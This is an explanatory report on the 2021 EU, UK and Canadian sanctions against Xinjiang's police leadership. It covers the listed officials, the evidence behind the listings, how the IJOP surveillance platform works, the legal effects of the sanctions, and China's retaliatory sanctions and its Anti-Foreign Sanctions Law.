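# The 2021 EU, UK and Canadian sanctions on Xinjiang's police leadership

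## Who was sanctioned in March 2021, and for what?

On 22 March 2021 the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada imposed sanctions on four Chinese officials and one police organisation over the mass detention and surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people of nearly 11 million. The United States sanctioned two of the four officials, Wang Junzheng and Chen Mingguo, on the same day, and had sanctioned the other two in July 2020. The EU and British measures freeze assets and ban the officials from travelling to the EU and the UK. The EU had not punished China over human rights since the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, according to DW's *China sanctions EU officials over Uyghur row* (2021), and neither had Canada, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Canada joins sanctions action against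 Xinjiang officials*. China announced sanctions on European politicians, researchers and institutions on the same day as the Western measures.

### Who runs security in Xinjiang

The Communist Party has final authority over policing in Xinjiang. Its Political and Legal Affairs Committee for the region directs the police, prosecutors, courts and prisons, according to *Policing East Turkistan* (Carrdus 2023), written for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group. Through a subordinate command, the committee also steers the local agencies that run what China calls vocational training centres and most outside researchers call internment camps. It initiates investigations itself, whereas such committees elsewhere in China mainly coordinate. For example, it flagged 1,869,310 people between July 2016 and June 2017 for using Zapya, a file-sharing app, according to The Strategist, the commentary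 site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI).

The Xinjiang Public Security Bureau (XPSB), the regional arm of China's police ministry, works under the committee's direction. British documents call the bureau the Public Security Department.

The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps (XPCC) is a state-owned economic and paramilitary organisation that administers parts of the region and has no close equivalent in Europe or North America. It grew out of the army and has its own courts, prosecutors, prisons and police. Of these bodies, the EU, UK and Canada sanctioned only the police force, the XPCC Public Security Bureau, which runs detention centres, on 22 March. The bureau's name misled some newsrooms, and DW reported that the EU had sanctioned a construction company.

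### The five listings

The EU published its reasons on the day it imposed the sanctions, in *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/478* (2021) in the Official Journal of the European Union. Read together, the entries are based more on the offices the men held than on what each man did. Three of the four men had headed the Political and Legal Affairs Committee in succession from November 2016 to the day of the listing. Two of the four had headed the XPSB, one after the other.

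Zhu Hailun led the committee and was deputy secretary of the regional Party from 2016 to 2019. He then became deputy head of the regional legislature, a post he left in February 2021, a month before the sanctions. The EU held him responsible for large-scale arbitrary detention because he was in charge of "overseeing and implementing" a programme of surveillance, detention and indoctrination, and noted that others had described him as its architect. Leaked documents support that description. In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published six Chinese documents on the camps and the surveillance system, and Zhu's signature is on five of them, according to ICIJ's *Xinjiang’s Architect of Mass Detention*. Zhu came to Xinjiang in 1975, aged 17. He ran the Party in Kashgar and Hotan, two mainly Uyghur cities, before taking over in the regional capital, Urumqi,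 after deadly riots there in 2009.

Wang Junzheng succeeded Zhu at the committee in February 2019 and stayed until September 2020. He also took charge of the XPCC in 2020, becoming its Party secretary in April and its political commissar in May. Citing both jobs, the EU accused him of responsibility for arbitrary detention, degrading treatment and violations of religious freedom. He was also the only one of the four officials it accused of responsibility for forced labour, over the XPCC's use of Uyghurs and other Muslims as a workforce, "in particular in cotton fields".

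Wang Mingshan ran the XPSB from 2017 to January 2021 and had led the committee since September 2020. He commanded the regional police while the camps grew fastest, and the EU called him "directly responsible" for carrying out the programme. As evidence, it cited the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police data system the XPSB had deployed to track millions of Uyghurs and flag people for the camps.

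Chen Mingguo's entry repeats the passage on the IJOP almost word for word. But Chen had become director of the XPSB only in January 2021, less than three months before his listing, and the police had been using the platform since at least 2017. The EU listed him because he headed the police force that ran the programme, which was still running. It did not name any order he gave or any detention he approved. The US Treasury likewise listed him and Wang Junzheng "[d]ue to their roles", as quoted in the law firm Venable's *Concerns Over Human Rights Abuses Result in New OFAC Sanctions* (2021). A person's position is a reasonable basis for a measure meant to put pressure on an institution, but it would be a weak basis for a finding of personal guilt.

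The XPCC Public Security Bureau is the only organisation among the five. The EU listed it as the body in charge of the XPCC's security policy, including the management of detention centres, and held it responsible for arbitrary detention, degrading treatment and violations of religious freedom. The British notice, which survives in the Government of Jersey's *Annex to Notice Financial Sanctions* (2021), names the bureau's director, Yang Guangqiu, but the UK did not sanction him.

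Britain's grounds were narrower than the EU's. For all five targets, it alleged violations of only the right not to suffer torture or cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and said they took place in the "training centres". Britain did not mention the IJOP in its reasons.

None of the three lists includes Chen Quanguo, Xinjiang's Party secretary since 2016, who outranked everyone on them. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Chinese Entity and Officials* had announced sanctions on him, Zhu, Wang Mingshan and the XPSB in July 2020. A second Treasury release, with nearly the same title, announced sanctions on the whole XPCC. The EU, the UK and Canada limited their sanctions on the XPCC to its police. Their announcements of 22 March do not explain why they left out Chen and the rest of the XPCC.

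### How the IJOP works

The fullest account of the platform is Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression*, published in May 2019. The organisation obtained a copy of the phone app that officials in Xinjiang use to communicate with the IJOP, and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it. The researchers had no password and never connected to the IJOP's servers, so they could see the tasks officials receive through the app but had to infer much of what happens in the central system.

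The platform first collects data from street cameras, checkpoints, visitor registers at housing estates and schools, and "wifi sniffers", which pick up the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also draws on records of electricity use, parcel deliveries and visits to petrol stations. Gates at some checkpoints read the serial numbers of people's phones as they walk through, without their knowledge. At people's homes or in the street, officials enter other details by hand, such as height, blood type, political affiliation, bank account and the colour of the car. The platform links all of this to the person's national identity number.

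It then looks for departures from what it treats as normal, such as a phone that goes silent, a long stay abroad, a trip outside the home district without police permission, or an unusually high electricity reading. At petrol stations, where drivers must swipe their identity cards, the platform checks whether the person buying the fuel is the registered owner of the car. It also treats the use of WhatsApp, Viber or any of about fifty other network tools as suspicious. Even a relative's new phone number can be enough to start an inquiry.

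Each alert reaches an officer's phone as an "investigative mission". For electricity alerts, the officer sees the meter reading and the dates, goes to question the household, and picks an explanation from a menu: new appliances, renovation work, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, or no explanation at all. The officer then records whether the police should investigate in depth. For people the platform recognises at a checkpoint, the code contains three possible instructions: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

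Officials, not the software, decide who goes to a camp. A leaked Party document, *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), shows how much of a safeguard that was in 2017. In the week of 19 to 25 June, the platform reported 24,412 "suspicious persons" to local authorities in four southern prefectures. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, nearly two in three, to camps for "education and training", placed 706 in criminal detention and put 2,096 under preventive surveillance. They could not detain most of the rest for the time being. The bulletin criticised local officials for not checking hard enough.

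Two later accounts suggest why so few people were let off. An official told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that every locality eventually had an arrest quota, and that he and his colleagues ended up arresting drunkards, brawlers and people they thought lazy. Nureli Abliz, an engineer who had worked for the Xinjiang government, told the Associated Press that superiors assured officers that "computers cannot lie".

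Sources disagree about how sophisticated the IJOP was. James Mulvenon, an American specialist in Chinese military documents, told ICIJ that it was a machine-learning platform that replaces human judgement with artificial intelligence. The US Treasury called it "AI-assisted" and an early case of a government using AI for racial profiling. Human Rights Watch was more cautious. It found that much of the app relied on simple conditional rules (if the driver is not the registered owner, investigate), though it could not tell what algorithms ran on the central system. Another of the leaked documents, *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), also suggests simple methods. It includes the results of a query that any database can run, a list of 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account at least three times.

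The newest evidence also suggests that the platform identified suspects mostly through labels, counting and arithmetic, and that these were enough to fill the camps. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press report, draws on leaked emails, a copy of the software and interviews with 16 former police officers, officials and engineers from Xinjiang. The software came from a Shanghai firm, Landasoft, which had copied it from an IBM product. (Human Rights Watch names a subsidiary of the state defence contractor CETC as the platform's supplier; both can be true if Landasoft's program ran inside CETC's system.) The software gave people labels such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Administrators then questioned them and worked out a risk score, often on a 100-point scale, with deductions for growing a beard, being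 between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur. A bug once wrongly put hundreds of people in the high-risk group. The platform does make some use of machine learning, because some of the cameras feeding it use facial recognition.

The sources also disagree about who runs the platform, which matters for the listings. Human Rights Watch found that the police manage it, while ASPI's researchers, according to The China Project's *How China controls Xinjiang*, concluded that the Political and Legal Affairs Committee does. The bulletins are consistent with the Party setting the tasks and the police carrying them out. Zhu wrote by hand on No. 14 that it should go to the committee's local secretaries and the heads of police, who were to step up their checks. Oddly, then, the EU cited the IJOP in its reasons for listing Chen Mingguo, who inherited it, but not in its reasons for listing Zhu, whose handwriting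 is on the orders. The platform has outlasted both men's time in those posts. *Hardwired Repression* (2026), a study of China's data centres by the American research group C4ADS, still describes it as a place where the authorities bring the region's surveillance data together.

### The evidence of detention

Dominic Raab, then British foreign secretary, told Parliament on 22 March that his government had relied on satellite images, survivors' testimony, official and leaked Chinese documents, reporting by Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, and visits to the region by British diplomats (*Treatment of Uyghur Muslims in Xinjiang*, 2021).

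The leaked documents are the strongest evidence, because officials wrote them for one another. Besides the bulletins, ICIJ had obtained a 2017 camp manual approved by Zhu. Staff were to double-lock dormitory doors, prevent escapes during classes and toilet breaks, and keep people for at least a year. They were also to award points for "ideological transformation", and these points helped determine when a person could leave. Mulvenon found that the leaked documents matched the format of other classified Chinese documents in every respect.

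The second important leak is a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the IJOP had flagged. *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (Human Rights Watch, 2020) analyses it. One woman was listed because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Human Rights Watch rang the number, and her sister answered. Others were listed for studying the Quran without permission, wearing a veil, repeatedly switching off a phone, or being born after 1980 and "untrustworthy". To check the list, Human Rights Watch showed it to Uyghurs abroad, who recognised 18 close relatives. The source of the list had also supplied footage from inside a detention facility, and the footage's embedded coordinates fell within a compound that ASPI had already identified as a camp. The work is careful, but outsiders cannot repeat all of it because Human Rights Watch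 withheld the exact place and some of the figures to protect the source.

Satellite pictures show fences and guard towers, but the governments depended on former detainees to learn why people were held and what happened to them inside. Sayragul Sauytbay, who found asylum in Sweden, described guards beating prisoners with electrified truncheons. Others have reported rape and water torture. Raab said visits by British diplomats had corroborated reports that the authorities were targeting particular ethnic groups. No independent investigator had been able to check the testimony in Xinjiang, and in Global Affairs Canada's *Foreign Ministers’ joint statement on Xinjiang* (2021) the sanctioning governments asked China to give UN investigators, journalists and diplomats unhindered access.

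The detention figures are the weakest part of the record. Raab spoke of over a million people detained without trial, and Global Affairs Canada's *Canada joins international partners in imposing new sanctions* (2021) gives "more than 1 million". Earlier sources had treated one million as an upper limit. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2019 that the camps were holding "up to one million", and SecurityWeek attributed "as many as one million" to experts cited by the UN. The figures may differ partly because more people passed through the camps in total than were inside on any given day. Carrdus's later figure of 1.8 million is cumulative, covering everyone arbitrarily held since 2016. China has published no count to check these figures against. The evidence safely supports a figure in the hundreds of thousands, and a million or more is plausible, but nobody outside the Chinese government can be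 precise.

### China's reply

China at first kept the camps secret. In October 2018, after satellite images and witnesses had made them hard to deny, Xinjiang's governor, Shohrat Zakir, acknowledged what he called "professional vocational training institutions" for people with extremist leanings. When ICIJ published its documents a year later, the Chinese embassy in London called them "pure fabrication and fake news". The embassy said the centres existed to prevent terrorism and that Xinjiang had not seen a terrorist attack in three years. It also said trainees learned Mandarin, job skills and the law, went home regularly and enjoyed full personal freedom.

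Some of this has a basis in fact. Rioters killed nearly 200 people in Urumqi in 2009, most of them Han Chinese, and from 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities. The leaked manual also provides for three to six months of job training, but only after people have completed their "initial training". It allows them to leave the premises only under escort, for illness or other special circumstances, which is incompatible with full personal freedom.

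The Aksu spreadsheet does not look like a list of extremists. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about a tenth of the detentions, and about four in five of those detainees were held because they were related to someone else under suspicion. None of them was accused of committing, planning or supporting violence. Outsiders cannot establish whether the camps contributed to the absence of attacks. China has maintained its position. In 2025 the Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it does not target any ethnic group and that there is "absolutely no such thing" as large-scale human rights violations in the region.

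## What do the sanctions forbid, and what effect have they had?

The sanctions bar the four officials from entering the EU, the UK and Canada, and restrict what people, banks and companies there may do for the officials and the XPCC Public Security Bureau. None of the three sanctions laws binds the Chinese authorities. How much the sanctions hurt the listed parties depends on whether they keep money abroad, want to travel or need something that foreigners sell.

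### The three laws

The EU's regulation of 22 March 2021 added names, most of them not Chinese, to a worldwide human rights regime that the EU had created three months earlier with the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2020/1998* (2020). The law firm Willkie's *EU sanctions multiple individuals and entities* (2021) counts eleven people and four entities, including targets in North Korea, Libya and Chechnya. Britain also had a worldwide law, the UK Government's *Global Human Rights Sanctions Regulations 2020*. Canada wrote new regulations for China alone, published in the Canada Gazette as the *Special Economic Measures (People's Republic of China) Regulations* (2021).

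| | EU | UK | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for listing | Responsibility for serious abuses, support for them or other involvement, or association with those responsible | "Reasonable grounds to suspect" involvement, or a link to someone involved | "Reasonable grounds to believe" that a person took part in gross and systematic violations in China, or is a current or former senior official; also relatives, associates and entities they control |
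| Prohibitions | Dealing with the party's funds or other assets; making funds or economic resources available to it, even indirectly; entry and transit | Dealing with the party's funds or other assets; making funds or economic resources available to it; entry | Dealing in the party's property anywhere in the world; supplying it with goods or financial services; entry |
| Penalties | Left to each member state, but "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" | Criminal penalties for breach or circumvention | Up to C$25,000, a year in prison or both on summary conviction; up to five years in prison on indictment |
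| Removal | Observations to the Council, which must then review the listing; review of the whole list at least once a year | Request to the government to change or revoke the listing | Written application to the foreign minister; a further one only after a material change in circumstances |

The British law covers fewer abuses than the EU's. It applies only to violations of the right to life, the right not to suffer torture or degrading treatment, and the right to be free from slavery and forced labour. It does not cover arbitrary detention, which is central to the EU's reasons for its sanctions. That probably explains why Britain based its case on ill-treatment inside the camps, although it could also have cited forced labour and did not.

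Canada's test is the loosest, because senior rank in the Chinese government is enough to meet it. Canada therefore did not strictly need to show that Chen Mingguo had done anything in his first weeks as police chief.

None of the three laws requires a court to approve a listing, and a listed party can ask the government that imposed the sanctions to reconsider. In Britain, the request falls under section 23 of the Sanctions Act, according to the UK Government's *How to request variation or revocation of a sanctions designation* (2023). In Canada, people who merely share a name with someone on the list, a real possibility with names like Wang and Chen, can ask the minister to certify that they are not the listed person. The minister has 30 days to decide.

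All three laws allow exceptions. EU countries can release frozen money for food, rent, medicine, lawyers' fees or humanitarian aid. The British Treasury can license transactions that would otherwise be illegal, as the UK Government explains in its note on the regulations. Canada's foreign minister can issue permits in exceptional cases, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canadian Sanctions Related to People’s Republic of China*.

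### A bank account and a shipment of cotton

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt discovers that one of its customers is the XPCC Public Security Bureau. The bank must freeze the account and immediately report it, including the amount held, to the German authorities. The bureau still owns the money but cannot withdraw it, transfer it or move it into different investments. Other people can still pay into the account, and it can still earn interest, but the bank must freeze those sums too.

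A bank in London would do much the same and report to the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation, as A&O Shearman's *UK Government Publishes Global Human Rights Sanctions* describes. Canadian law requires a bank in Toronto to check continually whether it holds a listed party's property. If the bank found the account, it would report it to the federal police or the intelligence service.

A trader can normally buy cotton from a company that the XPCC owns. The XPCC controls the listed police bureau, but the EU, the UK and Canada did not list the XPCC itself. A freeze on a listed party also covers property that the party owns or controls, but the police bureau does not own the XPCC. Britain's regime has no sanctions on goods or services, according to the UK Government's *Global human rights sanctions*.

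In March 2021, a careful lawyer might still have hesitated to approve trade with the XPCC. The EU and Canadian laws cover property that a listed person controls, and Wang Junzheng, who was listed, was then running the XPCC. British law defines control of an organisation broadly, as the ability to get one's way in its affairs "by whatever means". But Wang held the post on the Party's behalf, and nothing in the three governments' announcements suggests that they thought his listing froze the whole organisation. The EU's ban on indirect payments raises another doubt, since money from cotton sales might end up funding the XPCC's police. The regulation protects traders who neither knew this nor had reasonable cause to suspect it.

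Other laws may stop a shipment of Xinjiang cotton. In January 2021 Canada announced a ban on imports made with forced labour, which could apply to that cotton regardless of who sold it. U.S. Treasury sanctions make it illegal for an American trader to buy from the XPCC, or from any company in which it holds 50 percent or more, without a licence.

### The American measures

The United States had started earlier and gone further. In October 2019 its Commerce Department restricted exports to 28 Chinese entities over the repression in Xinjiang, including the XPSB and several surveillance companies. It added nine more in May 2020. Unlike an asset freeze, these restrictions are meant to keep American technology away from the police and their suppliers, whether or not they have bank accounts abroad.

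Financial sanctions followed in two rounds. On 9 July 2020 the U.S. Department of the Treasury sanctioned Chen Quanguo, the XPSB, former XPSB Party secretary Huo Liujun, and two of the four officials whom the other governments would sanction in 2021. It listed Chen as the leader of an organisation whose members had committed serious abuses during his tenure, a ground that does not require proof that he gave any particular order. On 31 July it added the XPCC, its commander, Peng Jiarui, and a former political commissar, Sun Jinlong. Companies had until 30 September to wind down certain dealings with XPCC subsidiaries. The XPCC listing had the most obvious commercial reach of all the financial measures taken up to March 2021.

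The United States added Wang Junzheng and Chen Mingguo to its sanctions list on 22 March 2021 in coordination with the UK, the EU and Canada, according to the law firm Wiley's *United States, Allies Sanction Chinese Officials for Human Rights Abuses* (2021). All four men were then under sanctions in all four jurisdictions. The UK Government's *UK sanctions perpetrators of gross human rights violations in Xinjiang* attributes this to "intensive diplomacy". The governments coordinated the names and the date, but each imposed its sanctions under its own law.

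### Who was left out

The American list included Chen Quanguo, the XPCC as a whole and the XPSB, but the EU, UK and Canadian lists included none of them. In the summer of 2020, the Uyghur Human Rights Project had welcomed the American sanctions on the XPCC and urged other countries to take similar steps. After the March 2021 announcement, a member of the British Parliament asked whether the government planned to sanction Chen Quanguo and Peng Jiarui.

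The Foreign Office's answer, which the website Parallel Parliament reproduces, did not mention either man. It said that Britain had acted with 30 other countries on "an agreed set of designations", which increased the reach and impact of the measures, and that it would keep other potential listings under close review. (The EU's 27 members, Canada and the United States make 29.)

This is a reasonable defence of a joint list, but it does not explain why the governments agreed on this one. EU rules would have allowed the listing of Chen Quanguo, because they cover people who plan, direct or order abuses, and the Treasury had said that he began the detention programme after arriving in the region. The case against him was at least as strong as the case against Chen Mingguo, the newly appointed police chief. A more likely explanation is political. Chen Quanguo sat in the Politburo, the Party's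 top leadership body of 25 people, so sanctioning him would have been a much bigger step, and an EU listing needs the consent of every member state. The governments did not give this as their reason, however.

The case for leaving out the XPCC is stronger. According to Canada's impact statement, the sanctions focus on individuals and a body in charge of security, rather than on China as a whole, to limit the harm to people who depend on the targets. The XPCC is an employer and an administration as well as an instrument of repression, so sanctions on all of it would affect many people who have no part in running camps.

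That argument does not work for the XPSB, which is a police force. The EU cited the bureau's use of the IJOP as a reason for listing two of its directors, yet it did not list the bureau. The EU bans providing listed parties with "economic resources", which include physical goods that the recipient could use to obtain money, goods or services. A European company would therefore risk breaking the sanctions by selling computer equipment to the XPCC's police, but not by selling the same equipment to the XPSB, although export controls might still apply.

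### What has changed on the lists

Canada eventually filled part of the gap on 10 December 2024, International Human Rights Day, when Global Affairs Canada's *Canada sanctions Chinese officials for human rights violations* (2024) announced sanctions on eight more current or former officials. The Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Special Economic Measures (People’s Republic of China) Regulations* (2024) confirms that Chen Quanguo was one of them. The others included Peng Jiarui, Huo Liujun and Shohrat Zakir, the governor who had publicly defended the camps in 2018. Some of the eight were sanctioned over repression in Tibet. Chen had left his Xinjiang post about three years earlier, so the listing could hold him to account for his past actions but could hardly influence how he ran the region.

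Canada has still not listed the XPCC or the XPSB. Justice Canada's *Special Economic Measures (People's Republic of China) Regulations*, current to 28 April 2026, list all five of the 2021 targets and the eight from 2024. The XPCC's police bureau remains the only organisation on the list.

Since April 2025 British ministers have had a faster way to list someone whom the United States, the EU, Australia or Canada has already sanctioned. They can do so without first having reasonable grounds of their own, if they consider it in the public interest. The listing lapses after 56 days unless ministers renew it, and after a second 56 days they must meet the ordinary test. Chen Quanguo would qualify because the United States and Canada have both sanctioned him. The British list still named Chen Mingguo in April 2026, according to a copy held by the Latvian data service Firmas.lv. The UK Government's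 *The UK Sanctions List* records that the government closed its separate register of asset freezes in January 2026, so British banks now have fewer lists to check.

EU listings expire unless the member states renew them. On 1 December 2026 the Council extended the framework for five years and maintained every listing until 8 December 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Human Rights* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU extends its global human rights sanctions until 2031* (2026) reports that the framework now runs to 8 December 2031 and covers 152 people and 49 entities worldwide.

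### Cost, message and pressure

Canada stated its aims more precisely than the others, so readers can check the results against them. In 2021 it wanted to pressure China to change its behaviour, to show that Canada stood with other countries in condemning the abuses, and to make the consequences of continuing them more serious.

The direct financial cost appears to be close to zero. No frozen asset belonging to any of the five is publicly known, and Canada never expected to find much. In its 2021 statement, it considered it unlikely that Canadian businesses had dealings with the targets, and in 2024 it believed that the eight new ones had no links with Canada. It also wrote in both statements that consulting the public beforehand would probably have led to "asset flight", but this sounds like standard wording. There could still be a small frozen account somewhere in Europe, since the regulation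 requires EU governments to report the funds they freeze to one another and to the European Commission, but not to publish the figures.

The sanctions did not visibly damage careers in China. Wang Junzheng became Party secretary of Tibet, the most powerful post in that region, in October 2021. According to the EU's updated entry for Chen Mingguo, which the data company Lursoft reproduces, he has headed Xinjiang's Political and Legal Affairs Committee since February 2024 and also sits on the region's top Party committee. All four officials listed in 2021 have therefore led the Political and Legal Affairs Committee. The British entry for Chen still gave his old police job in the April 2026 copy. Party leaders may have promoted both men for reasons unrelated to the sanctions, but the foreign listings did not prevent their promotion.

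Sending a message was the easiest aim to achieve, because announcing the sanctions was enough to do it. Joint action strengthened the message, and China retaliated the same day. It was less clear whom the sanctions held responsible, since three of the four jurisdictions punished Chen Quanguo's subordinates but not him. The director of the US Treasury's sanctions office made the American message conditional, saying that Chinese authorities would face consequences "as long as atrocities occur in Xinjiang", as quoted in Thompson Hine's *OFAC Sanctions Additional Chinese Officials for Human Rights Abuse in Xinjiang* (2021).

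Canada's own documents give little sign that the sanctions have succeeded in pressuring China. In 2021, Canada justified them by saying that "efforts to date have not convinced" China to accept accountability. In December 2024, after more than three and a half years of sanctions, it used the same words to justify the next round.

Detention in Xinjiang has changed since 2021 but has not clearly improved. According to the Canada Gazette's summary, the UN human rights office found in August 2022 that Uyghurs and other Muslims had faced arbitrary and discriminatory detention, and that China's policies "may constitute international crimes, including crimes against humanity". The office added that, even if China had reduced or ended the camp programme, the laws behind it remained in force and imprisonment was increasing. In August 2024 it again called on China to review those laws and investigate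 the allegations fully. By the end of that year, Canada interpreted recent reports as showing that the authorities had largely dissolved or converted the camps, while the region's capacity for high-security detention had grown significantly. Many Uyghurs abroad still could not reach their families.

The sanctions are hard to credit with closing the camps, because China had said the camps were closed in July 2019, twenty months before the joint sanctions. Canada did not believe this, and in 2021 wrote of strong evidence that they were still operating. By March 2021 the camps had also drawn years of press coverage, as well as American sanctions, so even a real decline after that could have had several causes. Moving people from camps to prisons may have made the system less conspicuous without freeing them. There is also no good evidence that repression would have been worse without the sanctions,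 though it is possible.

Surveillance shows even less sign of a response. By the C4ADS study's account, the IJOP was still in use in 2026.

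## How did China retaliate, and which of its sanctions remain?

China retaliated with three rounds of sanctions in March 2021. On 22 March it sanctioned ten people and four institutions in the EU, on 26 March nine people and four organisations in Britain, and on 27 March a Canadian MP, a Canadian parliamentary committee and two Americans. In total it sanctioned 22 people and nine organisations, compared with four officials and one police bureau on the joint Western list. China has since lifted its sanctions on the European Parliament and on serving British parliamentarians, and reportedly on a Dutch politician who became trade minister. It is not publicly known to have lifted those on the researchers, their institutes, or the Canadian and American targets.

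### The targets

DLA Piper's *China's Expanding Economic Sanctions Regime* (2021) sets out the three rounds. The names fall into four rough groups.

| | EU, 22 March | UK, 26 March | Canada and US, 27 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) Reinhard Bütikofer, Michael Gahler, Raphaël Glucksmann, Ilhan Kyuchyuk and Miriam Lexmann; Sjoerd Sjoerdsma (Netherlands), Samuel Cogolati (Belgium), Dovilė Šakalienė (Lithuania) | MPs Tom Tugendhat, Iain Duncan Smith, Neil O'Brien, Tim Loughton and Nusrat Ghani; peers David Alton and Helena Kennedy | Michael Chong, Canadian MP |
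| Researchers | Adrian Zenz, Björn Jerdén; the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) | Joanne Smith Finley | None |
| Official bodies and their members | European Parliament's Subcommittee on Human Rights; Political and Security Committee of the Council of the EU | None | Canadian House of Commons Subcommittee on International Human Rights; Gayle Manchin and Tony Perkins of the US Commission on International Religious Freedom |
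| Others | Alliance of Democracies Foundation (Denmark) | Geoffrey Nice, Uyghur Tribunal, Essex Court Chambers, China Research Group, Conservative Party Human Rights Commission | None |

Sixteen of the 22 people China sanctioned sat in a parliament, and several had pressed their colleagues to call the repression genocide. Sjoerdsma had put a motion to that effect to the Dutch parliament, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch minister to lead trade mission to China despite sanctions* (2026), and Cogolati had submitted a similar resolution in Belgium. The Canadian subcommittee had concluded in October 2020 that the repression was genocide. Beijing also banned Bütikofer, even though he was responsible for keeping up the European Parliament's contact with China as chair of its delegation for relations with the country.

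Zenz, a German scholar, had done much of the early research on the camps, using Chinese government documents. Smith Finley studies the Uyghurs at Newcastle University, and Jerdén headed the Swedish National China Centre. MERICS, in Berlin, covers China's economy, technology and politics as well as human rights, so the sanctions on it also affected people whose work had little to do with Xinjiang.

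The same was true of Essex Court Chambers, a group of self-employed barristers in London, a few of whom had written a legal opinion on the treatment of the Uyghurs. Nice, also a barrister, chaired the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry. The Political and Security Committee was the target most closely connected to EU foreign policy decisions. It consists of ambassadors from the member states and prepares the ministers' work.

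### What the measures forbid

The three announcements are worded similarly but differ in their terms. The first, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Announces Sanctions on Relevant EU Entities and Personnel* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, bars the listed Europeans and their families from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. It also restricts business with China for them and for "companies and institutions associated with them".

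China imposed wider measures on the British targets. Under the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Announces Sanctions on Relevant UK Individuals and Entities* (2021), it barred them and their immediate families from entry, froze any property they had in China, and forbade Chinese citizens and institutions to do business with them. The third notice, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Announces Sanctions on Relevant US and Canadian Individuals* (2021), mentions neither families nor frozen property, but it forbids Chinese citizens and institutions to have "exchanges" with the Canadian subcommittee, which rules out even unpaid meetings.

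The entry ban matters more than the asset freeze, since a British backbencher is unlikely to keep much property in China. The ban especially affects people who study the country for a living, and because it includes Hong Kong and Macau, it also keeps them out of universities and conferences there.

None of China's notices defines an "associated" institution or explains whether sanctions on a committee apply to each of its members. On a strict reading, China may have restricted diplomats from all 27 EU states. A university in Shanghai that wanted to invite a junior analyst from MERICS would have had to guess whether it could. The notices also do not cite a Chinese law or offer the targets a way to appeal.

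### The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law

Less than three months later, on 10 June 2021, the standing committee of China's national legislature adopted a law for such measures, the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. It allows government departments to list people and organisations that help draw up or carry out "discriminatory" foreign measures against China. It also covers their close relatives and organisations they run. The departments can refuse or cancel visas, deport people, freeze property and ban those targeted from dealing with anyone in China. A further clause covers those who endanger China's sovereignty, security or development interests, which is broad enough to include critics who had no part in sanctions.

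The law made the practice more orderly but gave the targets little protection. A listed person cannot appeal against a department's decision, though the department can suspend or cancel the measures if circumstances change. The EU, Britain and Canada all have a procedure for asking the government to reconsider. It is less clear whether the law governs the March 2021 measures, which China had imposed without it. The private database OpenSanctions, in its entry *Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS)*, places the institute in a collection that combines targets of the law with those on other Chinese lists, and marks the source as unofficial.

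In December 2024, after Canada listed eight more officials, China retaliated by using the law to sanction the Uyghur Rights Advocacy Project, the Canada Tibet Committee and 20 people connected with them. In the podcast *Hey China! Sanction this!*, Gurski (2026), a former Canadian intelligence analyst, interviews Margaret McCuaig-Johnston, a Canadian under Chinese sanctions who sits on the Uyghur group's advisory board.

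The law also allows China to lift countermeasures, and in April 2026 it lifted some in return for the EU lifting sanctions. The EU announced on 23 April that it had revoked its sanctions on two Chinese financial institutions. The next day China lifted its countermeasures on two banks in the EU, Urbo Bankas and Mano Bankas, and gave the EU's decision as the reason, according to Xinhua's *China lifts countermeasures against two EU financial institutions* (2026). By contrast, China removed the European and British politicians from its list even though neither the EU nor Britain gave up its Xinjiang sanctions in return.

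China uses informal pressure as well as formal listings. *China's sanctions gambit* (Bohman, Wong and Ferguson, 2025) distinguishes the listings from older methods such as opaque import restrictions and the selective enforcement of technical rules. China has also continued to add formal measures. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) describes new rules against foreign laws that apply outside their own country's borders and against foreign measures that harm Chinese supply chains. These rules are a bigger concern for companies than the March 2021 sanctions, which mostly targeted people.

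### China's justification and the reply to it

China accused its targets of spreading "lies and disinformation" and the Western governments of interfering in its internal affairs. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying's Regular Press Conference on March 23, 2021* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) gives the fullest version of its case. Hua said hostile politicians and scholars had fabricated the evidence from false "internal documents", victims' statements and unknown sources. She also said the Uyghur population had grown from 5.5 million to 12.8 million in 40 years, and that life expectancy had risen from 30 to 72.

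Even if those figures are right, they are little help in judging whether the authorities detained people without trial from 2017. The charge of fabrication would be more serious if true, but Hua did not show that any particular document was forged, and Xinjiang's governor had acknowledged the centres in 2018. Much of the rest of her answer concerned Western crimes, including the slave trade, Canada's residential schools and the wars in Iraq and Libya, which are good grounds for accusing Western governments of hypocrisy but do not rebut the allegations about Xinjiang.

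Hua spoke openly of retaliation, saying, "It's a courtesy to reciprocate what we receive." When a BBC reporter noted that China had so far sanctioned only people from the EU, Hua asked whether the reporter thought others should be sanctioned too. China imposed sanctions on British targets three days later.

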